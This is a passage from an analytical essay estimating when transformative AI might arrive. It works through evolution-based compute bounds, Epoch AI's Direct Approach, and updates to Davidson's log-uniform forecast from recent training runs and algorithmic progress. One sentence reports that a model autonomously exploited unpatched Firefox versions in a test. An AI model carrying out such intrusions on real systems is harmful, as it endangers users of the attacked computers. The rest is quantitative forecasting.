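Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this estimate by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a person. A human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, and the whole body uses about 100 watts. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight has produced less computation than an average joule of human food, so the human rate should give an upper limit on evolution's computation. Their limits were 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the body's. Their best guesses were 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

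These numbers depend on more than human efficiency. If all the sunlight absorbed in a billion years had powered computation at the human body's efficiency, the total would be about 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The other six OOMs come from further reductions in a spreadsheet, which their text does not explain, so 2 × 10^40 is a weak reason to lower Cotra's estimate. Her 10^25 FLOP/s fits easily within the energy budget, since at the body's efficiency it would take 10^12 watts, or about one part in 100,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

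### Whether evolution was lucky

Evolution might produce general intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, and everyone who wonders how hard it was would still live on a planet where it succeeded. Our existence therefore tells us little about the odds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* If intelligence evolved here only through extreme luck, rerunning evolution once with 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly fail to produce it.

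Erdil estimated the size of the correction in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In the model, life has to pass N "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The probability of passing all of them within a short time T is roughly proportional to T^N. Hanson's estimate of the distance between advanced civilisations implies that life passes all the steps on about one planet in 10^20. Engineers would have to run evolution for about 10^(20/N) times as long to raise that chance to near even.

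Making up for bad luck with a longer run on one planet adds two OOMs of computation if there are ten hard steps, and ten OOMs if there are two. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as three to twelve steps, for which the formula adds 6.7 to 1.7 OOMs, and report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably within six. Simulating 10^20 planets side by side would add twenty OOMs, so the longer run takes much less computation.

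The correction might also be zero. In Hanson's model, the hard steps on a successful planet are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps typically about as long as the time the planet has left. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, while apes evolved into humans within a few million, which is too fast for a hard step. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in that last stretch, evolution did not need luck to produce them. Luck at the origin of life wouldn't matter either, since engineers could start with working neurons.

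Erdil was still unsure. Without Hanson's estimate of how common civilisations are, the number of planets where evolution failed has no obvious limit, and it could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe.

### What evolution did and what engineers would need

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the evolution estimate often confuse the computation that took place during evolution with the computation people would need to get the same result on computers. A physical process can take a great deal of computation to simulate even if little of the process itself counts as computation, and a wasteful search can be easy to improve on.

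| Estimate | FLOP | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, with human efficiency and further reductions (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^37, at most 2 × 10^40 | Computation during evolution |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | Computation during evolution |
| Sunlight, starting from Landauer's limit (Erdil) | 10^45 | Ceiling on computation during evolution |
| All nervous systems, allowing for luck (Erdil) | 10^41 to 10^47 | Cost of a rerun |
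| One Minecraft computer for every animal | 5 × 10^48 | Cost of a rerun |
| Every atom, at one FLOP a second | 10^60 | Cost of a rerun |

The upper bound of the prior concerns how much compute engineers would need, and they have ways to use less than evolution did. Cotra notes that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, which is probably far more than an efficient search for intelligence would use. Which animals survive also depends on chance, while engineers could test directly for the abilities they want. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary search was so inefficient that he gave the evolution anchor a weight of 3% instead of Cotra's 10%. However, he did not say how many OOMs of compute better methods would save.

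Existing AI systems suggest that AI developers need far less computation than evolution did. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's training run took as much computation as the world's nervous systems performed in a hundredth of a second. GPT-4's took about two seconds' worth, if Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is right. If AI developers were no more efficient than natural selection, these systems should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. This comparison slightly overstates the developers' efficiency, since GPT-4 learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

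One of Erdil's commenters thought that the success of deep learning made the evolution estimate too implausible to consider. Erdil replied that nobody was using it as a central estimate, and that succeeding at easier tasks with far less compute does not show how much compute AGI needs.

Cotra considered lowering her estimate to reflect these savings, but left it at 10^41 because she might have undercounted in other ways. For example, she ignored the forerunners of neurons, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She admitted that assuming these errors cancel out was an easy fudge. She put 10% probability on higher requirements and thought 25% would be defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

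An upper bound of 10^41 seems reasonable, although no one has shown that the corrections cancel. The largest corrections require either an extremely detailed world or a great deal of luck, and engineers could avoid much of that detail by simplifying the world. A forecaster who finds these corrections more convincing should raise the bound or reserve more probability above it.

### Whether the bound is any use if the method fails

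Nobody expects TAI to come from rerunning evolution. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that developers almost certainly won't use the brute-force methods Cotra describes. He expects them to combine and improve narrower systems until some combination can automate enough of science.

Karnofsky still finds the estimates useful because they show when computation would stop being scarce. On Cotra's 2020 projections, developers could afford the largest training runs he could imagine needing by 2060, and as much computation as all animals in history have performed by 2100. By then they would also have had eighty years to collect data and find cheaper methods. Karnofsky said he would be significantly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2100, and put the probability that it would at about two in three. The bound could fail because some tasks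 might lack suitable training data, or might be impossible to learn by any amount of trial and error.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected even a soft bound, because an architecture such as GPT-3's might fail at any scale. In the passage that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, he made the same complaint about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Even if Moravec was right about the biology, he could not have known what a given amount of computation would achieve. The first AGI might also include a large component that is not a neural network, in which case Cotra's parameter counts would not describe it.

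Yudkowsky's doubt about scaling up GPT-3 looks weaker in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind he expected had appeared. Developers also changed their methods, most visibly in 2024, when they began having models spend more computation on reasoning before answering. So no one has run the literal experiment of enlarging GPT-3 and changing nothing else, but something close to Karnofsky's version, which includes continued innovation, has gone well. Yudkowsky's logical point still holds for larger scales, since success at one amount of compute does not guarantee success with a billion times more.

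The same objection applies to the evolution estimate in a different form. Evolution did produce intelligence, but engineers would have to reproduce the process as a search over possible brain designs, and Lin doubts that anyone knows how to define that search. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, with many feedback loops, and the wiring changes during an animal's life. If engineers searched a set of designs that left out whatever makes brains intelligent, they would fail however much compute they had. If the set were broad enough to be sure of including it, it might be too large to search. Raising the upper bound would not account for the first possibility, which belongs in the reserved tail because no amount of compute would be enough.

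### The Direct Approach, a bound without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases the upper bound on a language model that imitates people instead of on evolution. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that if experts can't tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. A model that could write whole scientific papers to this standard would probably be transformative. They use scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model.

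They take their scaling law from DeepMind's work on the language model Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. With α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and the best split of compute C between parameters and data, the reducible loss R falls roughly as C^−0.15.

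The reducible loss also measures how easy it is to tell the model's text from human text. It is the average evidence that each token of human text gives to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write any given passage. If the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, the average number of tokens needed is about 1.76/R. Human judges are slower by some factor s, so they need

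K ≈ 1.76 s / R.

The forecaster then chooses how large K must be for the model to be transformative and works backwards to the compute.

Epoch AI polled its own staff for estimates of both s and K. Its version of the model puts the median of s at 53, with a 70% chance that s lies between about 10 and 290. The median for the necessary K is about 21,000 tokens, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2,000 and 222,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

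These middle values imply a requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP. Chinchilla's training run used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which corresponds to a reducible loss of about 0.2 under the scaling law. At that loss, a human expert would need about 470 tokens, or about a page, to identify the model as the author. Reaching 21,000 tokens requires a roughly 45-fold increase in K. Because K grows only as C^0.15, a tenfold increase in K takes about 6.5 OOMs of compute, and a 45-fold increase takes almost 11.

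Epoch AI made two adjustments to the full distribution. It reduced the probability of low requirements because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced TAI. It also moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying the distance in OOMs by five-sevenths, so 10^35 FLOP became about 10^32. It made this second adjustment because people will probably find a way to automate research that needs less compute than imitating human text so precisely. The figures assume 2023 algorithms, while Cotra's assume 2020 algorithms, so the two are not directly comparable.

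Combined with Epoch AI's projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI noted that these outputs were not its authors' overall views.

The Direct Approach is no more precise than the biological estimates. Each OOM in K corresponds to 6.5 OOMs of compute, so the staff's 80% range for K alone spans about thirteen OOMs of compute, and their 70% range for s spans almost ten. The calculation also extends the scaling law far beyond the training runs that DeepMind measured, and from internet text to scientific work.

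Researchers can already test parts of this method. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their results with an ideal judge's would give an estimate of s. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go, and check its predictions against the compute it took to master those games. The result is only an upper bound because a program can, for example, play Go superbly in a style that no expert would mistake for a human's.

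Epoch AI revised the model several times in 2023, including its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress. The latest listed change, from March 2024, only disabled the page's interactive controls, so the published forecast still uses 10^25 FLOP as the compute of the largest training run to date.

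## From the distribution to a forecast: Davidson's calculation, then and now

Once the bounds are fixed, a forecaster needs to know how many OOMs training runs have already covered and how many more they will cover by the date in question. Davidson worked these out in 2021 for the end of 2036. He chose that year because Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and a shared date made the two estimates easier to compare. Davidson's forecast was for AGI, which he defined by ability and cost, while Karnofsky's was for transformative AI.

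### The 2021 calculation

Davidson fitted the whole calculation into a footnote:

1. With 20% reserved for requirements above 10^41 FLOP, each of the twenty OOMs between the bounds starts with 4%.
2. Training runs had already passed 2.7 OOMs without producing AGI. Redistributing their probability raises each remaining OOM to about 4.5%.
3. If the largest run grows by another 3.3 OOMs by 2036, the chance of AGI is 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%. If it grows by 6.3 OOMs, the chance is 28%.

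His main text gives 29% for the last figure, a difference too small to matter. The 2.7 is also slightly off, since he says GPT-3 used about 300 times brain debugging compute, which is 2.5 OOMs. Correcting this lowers both forecasts by less than half a percentage point.

The 3.3 and 6.3 come from two guesses about spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. A $100 million run would cost 22 times as much (1.3 OOMs), and a $100 billion run 22,000 times as much (4.3 OOMs). Davidson added two OOMs to each because he expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. His conservative scenario therefore ends with a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP and his aggressive one with about 6 × 10^29.

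Davidson called $100 million conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier systems had shown large returns. With equal weight on the two spending scenarios, the log-uniform prior gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2036. His three other compute models give lower probabilities.

| Model | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
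|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform between brain debugging and evolution compute | 15% | 29% |
| Repeated trials, 50% by evolution compute | 13% | 22% |
| Repeated trials, 50% by lifetime compute | 8.9% | 16% |
| Repeated trials, based on the relative importance of research and compute | 7% | 13% |
| Average of the four | 11% | 20% |

The first two models start from the same lower bound, but the log-uniform prior puts 80% of its probability below 10^41 FLOP, while the other puts only 50% there. Davidson averaged all four models to get 15% for compute-based forecasting as a whole. His final estimate of 8% also draws on calendar time and the number of researchers, and it excludes the log-uniform model.

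### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 1,700 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 OOMs more. Davidson's conservative scenario allowed for growth of 3.3 OOMs by 2036. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so almost all of that growth took five years instead of sixteen. His aggressive scenario would require another 3.1 OOMs.

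Somebody may already have done a larger run. The leading companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an unusual exception covered by the same report, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities.

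backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Many of the models used considerably less compute. But "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

Training compute has also become harder to define. Epoch AI points out that the first stage, pretraining, used to account for 90–99% of the total. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The usual totals often leave this compute out. A distilled model can appear to have needed very little compute if the total excludes what went into the larger model.

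### The forecast with physical compute

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known run is 5.7 OOMs above Davidson's lower bound. The update formula, with his 20% tail, gives each remaining OOM a probability of

1 / (25 − 5.7) = 5.2%.

If the frontier is really at 10^27 FLOP, the result is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the secrecy about recent runs matters little for this part of the forecast. The choice between Grok 4 and the smaller Claude models also matters little, since a frontier at 10^26 FLOP would give 5.0%.

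The absence of AGI so far is not surprising on this model, which in 2021 implied about a 14% chance that AGI would arrive with training compute between GPT-3's and Grok 4's. Someone who still expects the largest run of 2036 to match Davidson's aggressive scenario should now put the chance of AGI by then at 16%, down from 28%, because developers have covered half the orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and that run without reaching AGI.

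The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.70 OOMs a year, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 0.70 × 5.2%, or 3.6%. The ends of the interval give 3.1% and 4.0%. As long as the growth rate holds, the chance that AGI arrives in any given later year, estimated today, is also 3.6%. If a year passes without AGI, the chance for the following year rises to 3.8%.

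The growth rate may not hold. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI, and this trend may end around 2027. Without it, growth would fall to about 0.47 OOMs a year and the annual chance to 2.4%, unless developers compensate by using more chips.

The number of chips is also limited. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Luke Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the largest training run used a constant share of the world's capacity, the first rate would give an annual chance of 2.7% and the second 2.1%.

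Over a decade, these differences become very large. Fivefold annual growth would imply a training run of 5 × 10^33 FLOP in 2036. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, these would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the 2036 run would need about two million such data centres. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would imply a run of 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which would need about two thousand. That is still enormous, but less implausible because chips will also improve.

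The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 36% at the faster growth rate and 21% at the slower one. The 21% is almost the same as Davidson's 22% from 2021. Compute has grown much faster than in his conservative scenario, but the orders of magnitude it has already covered no longer count towards the forecast, and fewer years remain.

### Physical or effective compute

All these figures, including Davidson's, count physical compute and exclude improvements in algorithms. If C is defined relative to the algorithms of 2020, efficiency gains use up OOMs just as larger training runs do.

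Anthropic disclosed that one Claude model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 had already used five times that limit. If the log-uniform prior is applied to physical compute, it would have given the Claude model no chance of being the first AGI, even if it was the most capable system anyone had built. A forecaster who counts physical compute therefore has to assume that a better algorithm can't help unless the training run also sets a compute record, which is hard to defend.

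Counting effective compute is simpler than arguing that the even spread already covers future discoveries. If the spread did cover them, C would fall with each discovery, and the failure of older methods at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer rule out all lower values.

This is also problematic because neither bound is really about 2020 algorithms. A better way to train language models doesn't change the compute needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks or to carry out evolution's search. Effective compute therefore makes most sense for the part of the range where something like a neural network would be sufficient, and becomes more dubious toward 10^41 FLOP.

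#### Three rates of algorithmic progress

If Davidson had added algorithmic progress that halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years, about the rate Cotra assumed, the requirement would have fallen by 1.9 OOMs by 2036. His two forecasts would have risen from 15% to 23% and from 28% to 37%.

Later estimates of efficiency gains are much higher. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gain at threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the post in which Anthropic made its disclosure, Jared Kaplan does not treat compute as a good guide to capability. He attributes the new models' modest compute to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

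Some arithmetic suggests that sixfold annual gains are roughly the right size. Five years of them multiply Grok 4's compute by about 7,800, giving an effective compute of about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Six years multiply a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP by about 47,000, giving 5 × 10^30. A frontier Claude model with a fifth of Grok 4's physical compute therefore comes out slightly ahead, as it should, but with threefold gains it comes out behind. The check is rough because nobody outside the companies knows the exact totals, and one company's algorithms may be better than another's.

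The next table repeats the forecast for each rate, taking Grok 4 as today's frontier and crediting it with five years of algorithmic progress. The forecasts assume that physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that Davidson's bounds and 20% tail still apply.

| Algorithmic progress | OOMs passed | Chance per OOM | OOMs per year | Chance in the next year | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
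| None (physical compute) | 5.7 | 5.2% | 0.70 | 3.6% | 36% |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 6.3 | 5.3% | 0.82 | 4.4% | 44% |
| Threefold a year | 8.1 | 5.9% | 1.18 | 7.0% | 70% |
| Sixfold a year | 9.6 | 6.5% | 1.48 | 9.6% | 68% |

Counting sixfold progress nearly triples the chance of AGI in the next year. Most of the increase comes from the growth rate, which doubles, while the chance per OOM rises by only a quarter. AGI becomes more likely than not by early 2032 instead of 2040.

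The sixfold row's total by 2036 is slightly lower than the threefold row's. At 1.48 OOMs a year, effective compute reaches 10^41 FLOP around the end of 2033, and after that only the reserved tail is left. The tail has also grown from 20% to 32%, because more OOMs have already passed without AGI. The last column mostly reflects how much probability the forecaster placed below U at the start, so the forecast for the next year or two is more useful.

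#### How far to trust the efficiency figures

The rate of algorithmic progress can depend on how progress is measured. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins. This measure can miss large differences in capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149.

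The measures have recently diverged in the opposite direction too. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. A forecaster who estimated the growth of effective compute from that loss curve would think AGI much more likely in the next year than one who estimated it from benchmark scores. Benchmark scores seem the better choice because C is the compute needed for broadly useful abilities, although the scores depend on which tests are included.

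Algorithmic gains can also depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. There is then no single rate for converting physical compute into effective compute. Tests on small models will underrate the technique, while measurements at the frontier will credit the algorithm with a gain that appeared only because the run was so large. If physical compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing as well.

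So a forecaster shouldn't assume that algorithms will keep improving sixfold a year regardless of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, which researchers need for their experiments. They study METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies that growth in one is proportional to growth in the other.

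The same idea changes the forecast if physical growth slows. Suppose it slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, in line with new chip capacity, which is a fall of 43% in OOMs. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, effective compute grows by 0.84 OOMs a year instead of 1.48, and the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 9.6% to 5.5%. If only physical growth slows, the chance falls only to 7.6%.

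Progress could instead speed up. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes, by construction, a runaway process in which AI improves its own algorithms without more compute. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to accelerate progress by doing a growing share of algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

So far the effect seems small. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is one part of research and experiments also need compute. The post also attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall progress to algorithms. If compute has grown fivefold a year, even a 60% share implies that algorithmic efficiency has grown at least elevenfold a year. Either algorithms have improved faster than Ho and colleagues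 estimate, or the compute of the best models has grown more slowly than that of the largest ones. Anthropic's figures make the second explanation quite plausible.

A probability between 5% and 10% for the next year seems a fair reading of the log-uniform prior with Davidson's bounds, because the arguments for counting algorithmic progress are strong and correcting the most likely errors in the sixfold rate would still leave some of that progress. The 3.6% from counting only physical compute is better treated as a lower limit, as long as compute keeps growing at its recent rate.

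### Whether the OOMs already passed are empty

Every version of the calculation assumes that no training run so far has used enough compute to produce transformative AI. This was uncontroversial in 2021, when GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at most other tasks.

Current systems are very different. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser on its own, for about $1,000 each, by studying published security patches and working out how to attack computers that had not yet installed them. Biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report both findings in *The Epoch Brief*, which also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best agents can now do most of METR's original set of tasks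 for measuring time horizons, so it no longer distinguishes well between them.

Whether today's models count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads Davidson's requirement that a system match any human at "virtually any cognitive task". They beat nearly everyone at some tasks but remain unreliable at others. A reader who interprets "virtually any" generously could argue that they are close. On the strict reading, a system must match the best human at each task, which is much harder.

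The test for TAI is its effect on the world, and nothing like the tenfold rise in economic growth that Cotra described has happened. This is weaker evidence about C than it looks, because a company can finish training a model long before other companies have reorganised their work around it, and before anyone has built the factories and laboratories that faster growth would need. Cotra's proxy is about what would happen if many copies of a model were at work everywhere, and a model released last month has not yet been deployed that widely.

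A forecaster can allow for this delay by not yet ruling out the most recent OOMs. If they think a year is too short to judge, then counting only physical compute, last year's growth covered 0.70 OOMs at 5.0% each, which leaves a 3.5% chance that the compute of the largest existing runs is already enough for TAI. With sixfold algorithmic progress included, growth covered 1.48 OOMs at 5.9% each, and the chance is 8.7%. Allowing two years roughly doubles the 3.5% and raises the 8.7% to 16%.

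The allowance also changes which event is being forecast. A 9.6% chance for the next year is the chance that effective compute crosses the requirement in that time. The economic effects that define TAI would come later, because putting the system to work takes time, and a forecast of when they occur has to add that delay. Without the delay, the forecast is of when a sufficient system will exist, and people may not recognise such a system when it arrives.

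## How far the bounds, the tail and the shape decide the result

These forecasts all use Davidson's bounds and his 20% tail, but other forecasters could reasonably choose differently. To compare the choices, suppose the largest training run has reached 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known total. With L at 10^21 FLOP, U at 10^41 FLOP and w at 0.8, there is a 5.3% chance that the next OOM contains C.

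### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The median is the value that C is equally likely to be above or below, given that 10^27 FLOP was not enough.

| Change | Chance for the next OOM | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 10^36.5 FLOP |
| U = 10^35 FLOP | 8.7% | 10^32.8 FLOP |
| U = 10^47 FLOP | 3.8% | 10^40.3 FLOP |
| U = 10^60 FLOP | 2.3% | 10^48.4 FLOP |
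| L = 10^15 FLOP | 4.9% | 10^37.3 FLOP |
| L = 10^24 FLOP | 5.5% | 10^36.1 FLOP |
| L = 10^28 FLOP | 0% | 10^36.1 FLOP |
| No reserved tail | 7.1% | 10^34 FLOP |
| 50% reserved tail | 2.9% | Above U |

The alternative values of U roughly correspond to the Direct Approach, evolution with an allowance for luck, and a simulation of every atom. For L, 10^15 FLOP is one second of a brain's computation and 10^24 FLOP is a lifetime of it.

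Once compute has passed the lower bound, that bound matters much less than the upper bound. With n OOMs between the bounds and k of them already passed, the chance for the next OOM is 1/(n/w − k). Raising U by one OOM adds 1/w, or 1.25, to the denominator. Lowering L by one OOM adds the same 1.25 but also raises k by one, so the denominator grows by only 0.25. Near these starting values, a change in U therefore has about five times the effect of an equal change in L.

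A lower bound above current compute is the exception. Someone who thinks that matching a brain takes 10^22 FLOP/s, and that developers need two weeks of debugging, would set L at 10^28 FLOP. They would give the next OOM no chance and the one after it 6.2%. But nobody's uncertainty about the brain has such a sharp cutoff. If a forecaster starts with 90% confidence in an L of 10^21 FLOP and 10% in an L of 10^28, the next OOM gets a 4.6% chance, close to the original 5.3%.

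The upper bound and the tail matter much more. With U at 10^35 FLOP and no tail, the next OOM has a 12.5% chance. With U at 10^60 FLOP and half the probability in the tail, it has a 1.4% chance. But few people should hold either combination, because raising U and enlarging the tail are partly two ways of accounting for the same high compute requirements. A forecaster who raises U from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP has already covered many of the cases the tail was meant for, and could reasonably shrink the tail. U at 10^60 FLOP with no tail gives 3.0%, and U at 10^35 FLOP with a 50% tail gives 4.5%. The near-term chance depends on the probability per OOM, w/n, and quite different pairs of w and n can give similar values.

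Davidson also tried assigning another 20% probability to AGI being impossible, on top of the 20% already assigned to requirements above evolution compute. In his aggressive spending scenario, this lowered the log-uniform forecast for 2036 from 28% to 22%. With compute at 10^27 FLOP, the same change lowers the chance of reaching AGI in the next OOM from 5.3% to 4.0%.

To forecast for a given year, the forecaster still has to multiply by the growth of compute. Fivefold annual growth in physical compute is 0.70 OOMs, and adding sixfold algorithmic progress makes it 1.48. Including algorithmic progress raises the chance for the coming year from 3.7% to 7.8%, with the current frontier held at 10^27 FLOP. Offsetting that increase would require raising U from 10^41 to about 10^58 FLOP. For the next few years, how to count algorithmic progress therefore matters more than whether evolution used 10^41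 or 10^43 FLOP.

### Averaging over several upper bounds

A forecaster who can't choose between values of U can average over them. If they begin with equal confidence in the four values in the table and keep L and the tail as before, the chance for the next OOM is 4.8%.

The weights in the average have to be updated on what has already happened. In an example of Davidson's, God flips a coin to decide how a red button works. If the coin lands heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it lands tails, the chance is 1%. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. After one silent press, tails is much more likely than heads, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. Someone who kept the coin at 50:50 would have inconsistent probabilities, and an opponent could offer them a set of bets that guaranteed them a loss.

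The same rule applies to upper bounds, although the effect is far smaller. The chance that 10^27 FLOP would not be enough was 66% with U at 10^35 FLOP and 88% with U at 10^60 FLOP. The absence of TAI over six OOMs therefore raises the weight on 10^60 only from 25% to 28% and lowers the weight on 10^35 to 21%, so it is very weak evidence about which bound is right.

The average of several log-uniform priors with different upper bounds is not log-uniform. All four cover the range up to 10^35 FLOP, but only one extends beyond 10^47. Each OOM below 10^35 gets 4.8% of the probability, compared with 2.9% between 10^35 and 10^41, 1.6% between 10^41 and 10^47, and 0.7% above that. So someone who is unsure about the upper bound should give less probability to higher OOMs, rather than spreading it evenly up to the highest value they consider possible.

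### Davidson's four models

The forecast also depends on the shape of the distribution. Davidson's 2021 comparison gives some idea of how much, although his models differ in other ways too. Averaged over his two spending scenarios, the chances of AGI by 2036 were:

| Model | Starting point | Anchor | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10^21 FLOP | 80% by evolution compute | 22% |
| Repeated trials, evolutionary anchor | 10^21 FLOP | 50% by evolution compute | 18% |
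| Repeated trials, lifetime anchor | $1 of compute in 1956 | 50% by lifetime compute | 12% |
| Repeated trials, research-based | $1 of compute in 1956 | Relative importance of research and compute | 11% |

The lifetime anchor gives a lower probability than the evolutionary one because it starts earlier. Davidson assumed that the price of computation fell by eleven OOMs between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest run rose from his notional $1 to $4.6 million. The models that start in 1956 therefore include almost eighteen OOMs of failed attempts before 2020, compared with about two and a half for the models that start at 10^21 FLOP.

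Those extra failures greatly lower the forecast in a repeated-trials model. If the lifetime anchor also started at 10^21 FLOP, its 2036 forecast would rise from 12% to about 45%. The starting point is therefore one of the most important choices in Davidson's main framework but one of the least important in the log-uniform version.

The log-uniform and evolutionary models differ mainly at the upper end, where only the log-uniform model has a point by which AGI is very likely. Davidson thinks a uniform distribution should be used only when there is such an end-point. If the end-point is arbitrary, he argues, the probability of each step is also arbitrary, and it drops suddenly to zero once the end-point is passed.

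The reserved tail softens the drop at the end but doesn't address the objection that the drop is arbitrary. A forecaster still needs a reason to treat 10^41 FLOP as special, and the existence of humans is a fairly good one. Someone who finds that reason weak can use the evolutionary anchor instead, which gives 3.7% for the next OOM. That model also depends on the estimate for evolution, but less strongly than the log-uniform prior does. Raising the estimate from 10^35 to 10^60 FLOP lowers its result from 4.8% to 2.2%, while the log-uniform result falls from 8.7% to 2.3%.

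### Whether shape matters by more than a factor of two

Davidson expected that replacing his framework with another would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster kept the same views on how hard AGI is, how to learn from past failures and how fast inputs will grow.

His own four models slightly exceed that limit. The log-uniform forecast is 2.1 times the research-based one if spending reaches $100 million and 2.2 times if it reaches $100 billion. But this isn't a fair test, because the models also differ in how hard they assume AGI is and when they start counting failures.

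The comparison is fairer if the repeated-trials model has the same starting point as the log-uniform prior and the same 80% chance of transformative AI by 10^41 FLOP. Its forecasts for 2036 are then about 31% and 46% in the two spending scenarios, compared with 15% and 28% for the log-uniform prior. The ratios are 2.1 and 1.6, so the claimed limit holds only approximately.

The same test works from today's position. Each distribution below initially has 80% of its probability between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, and is then updated on TAI not having arrived by 10^27 FLOP.

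| Shape over the exponent of C | Next OOM | Next ten OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 5.3% | 53% |
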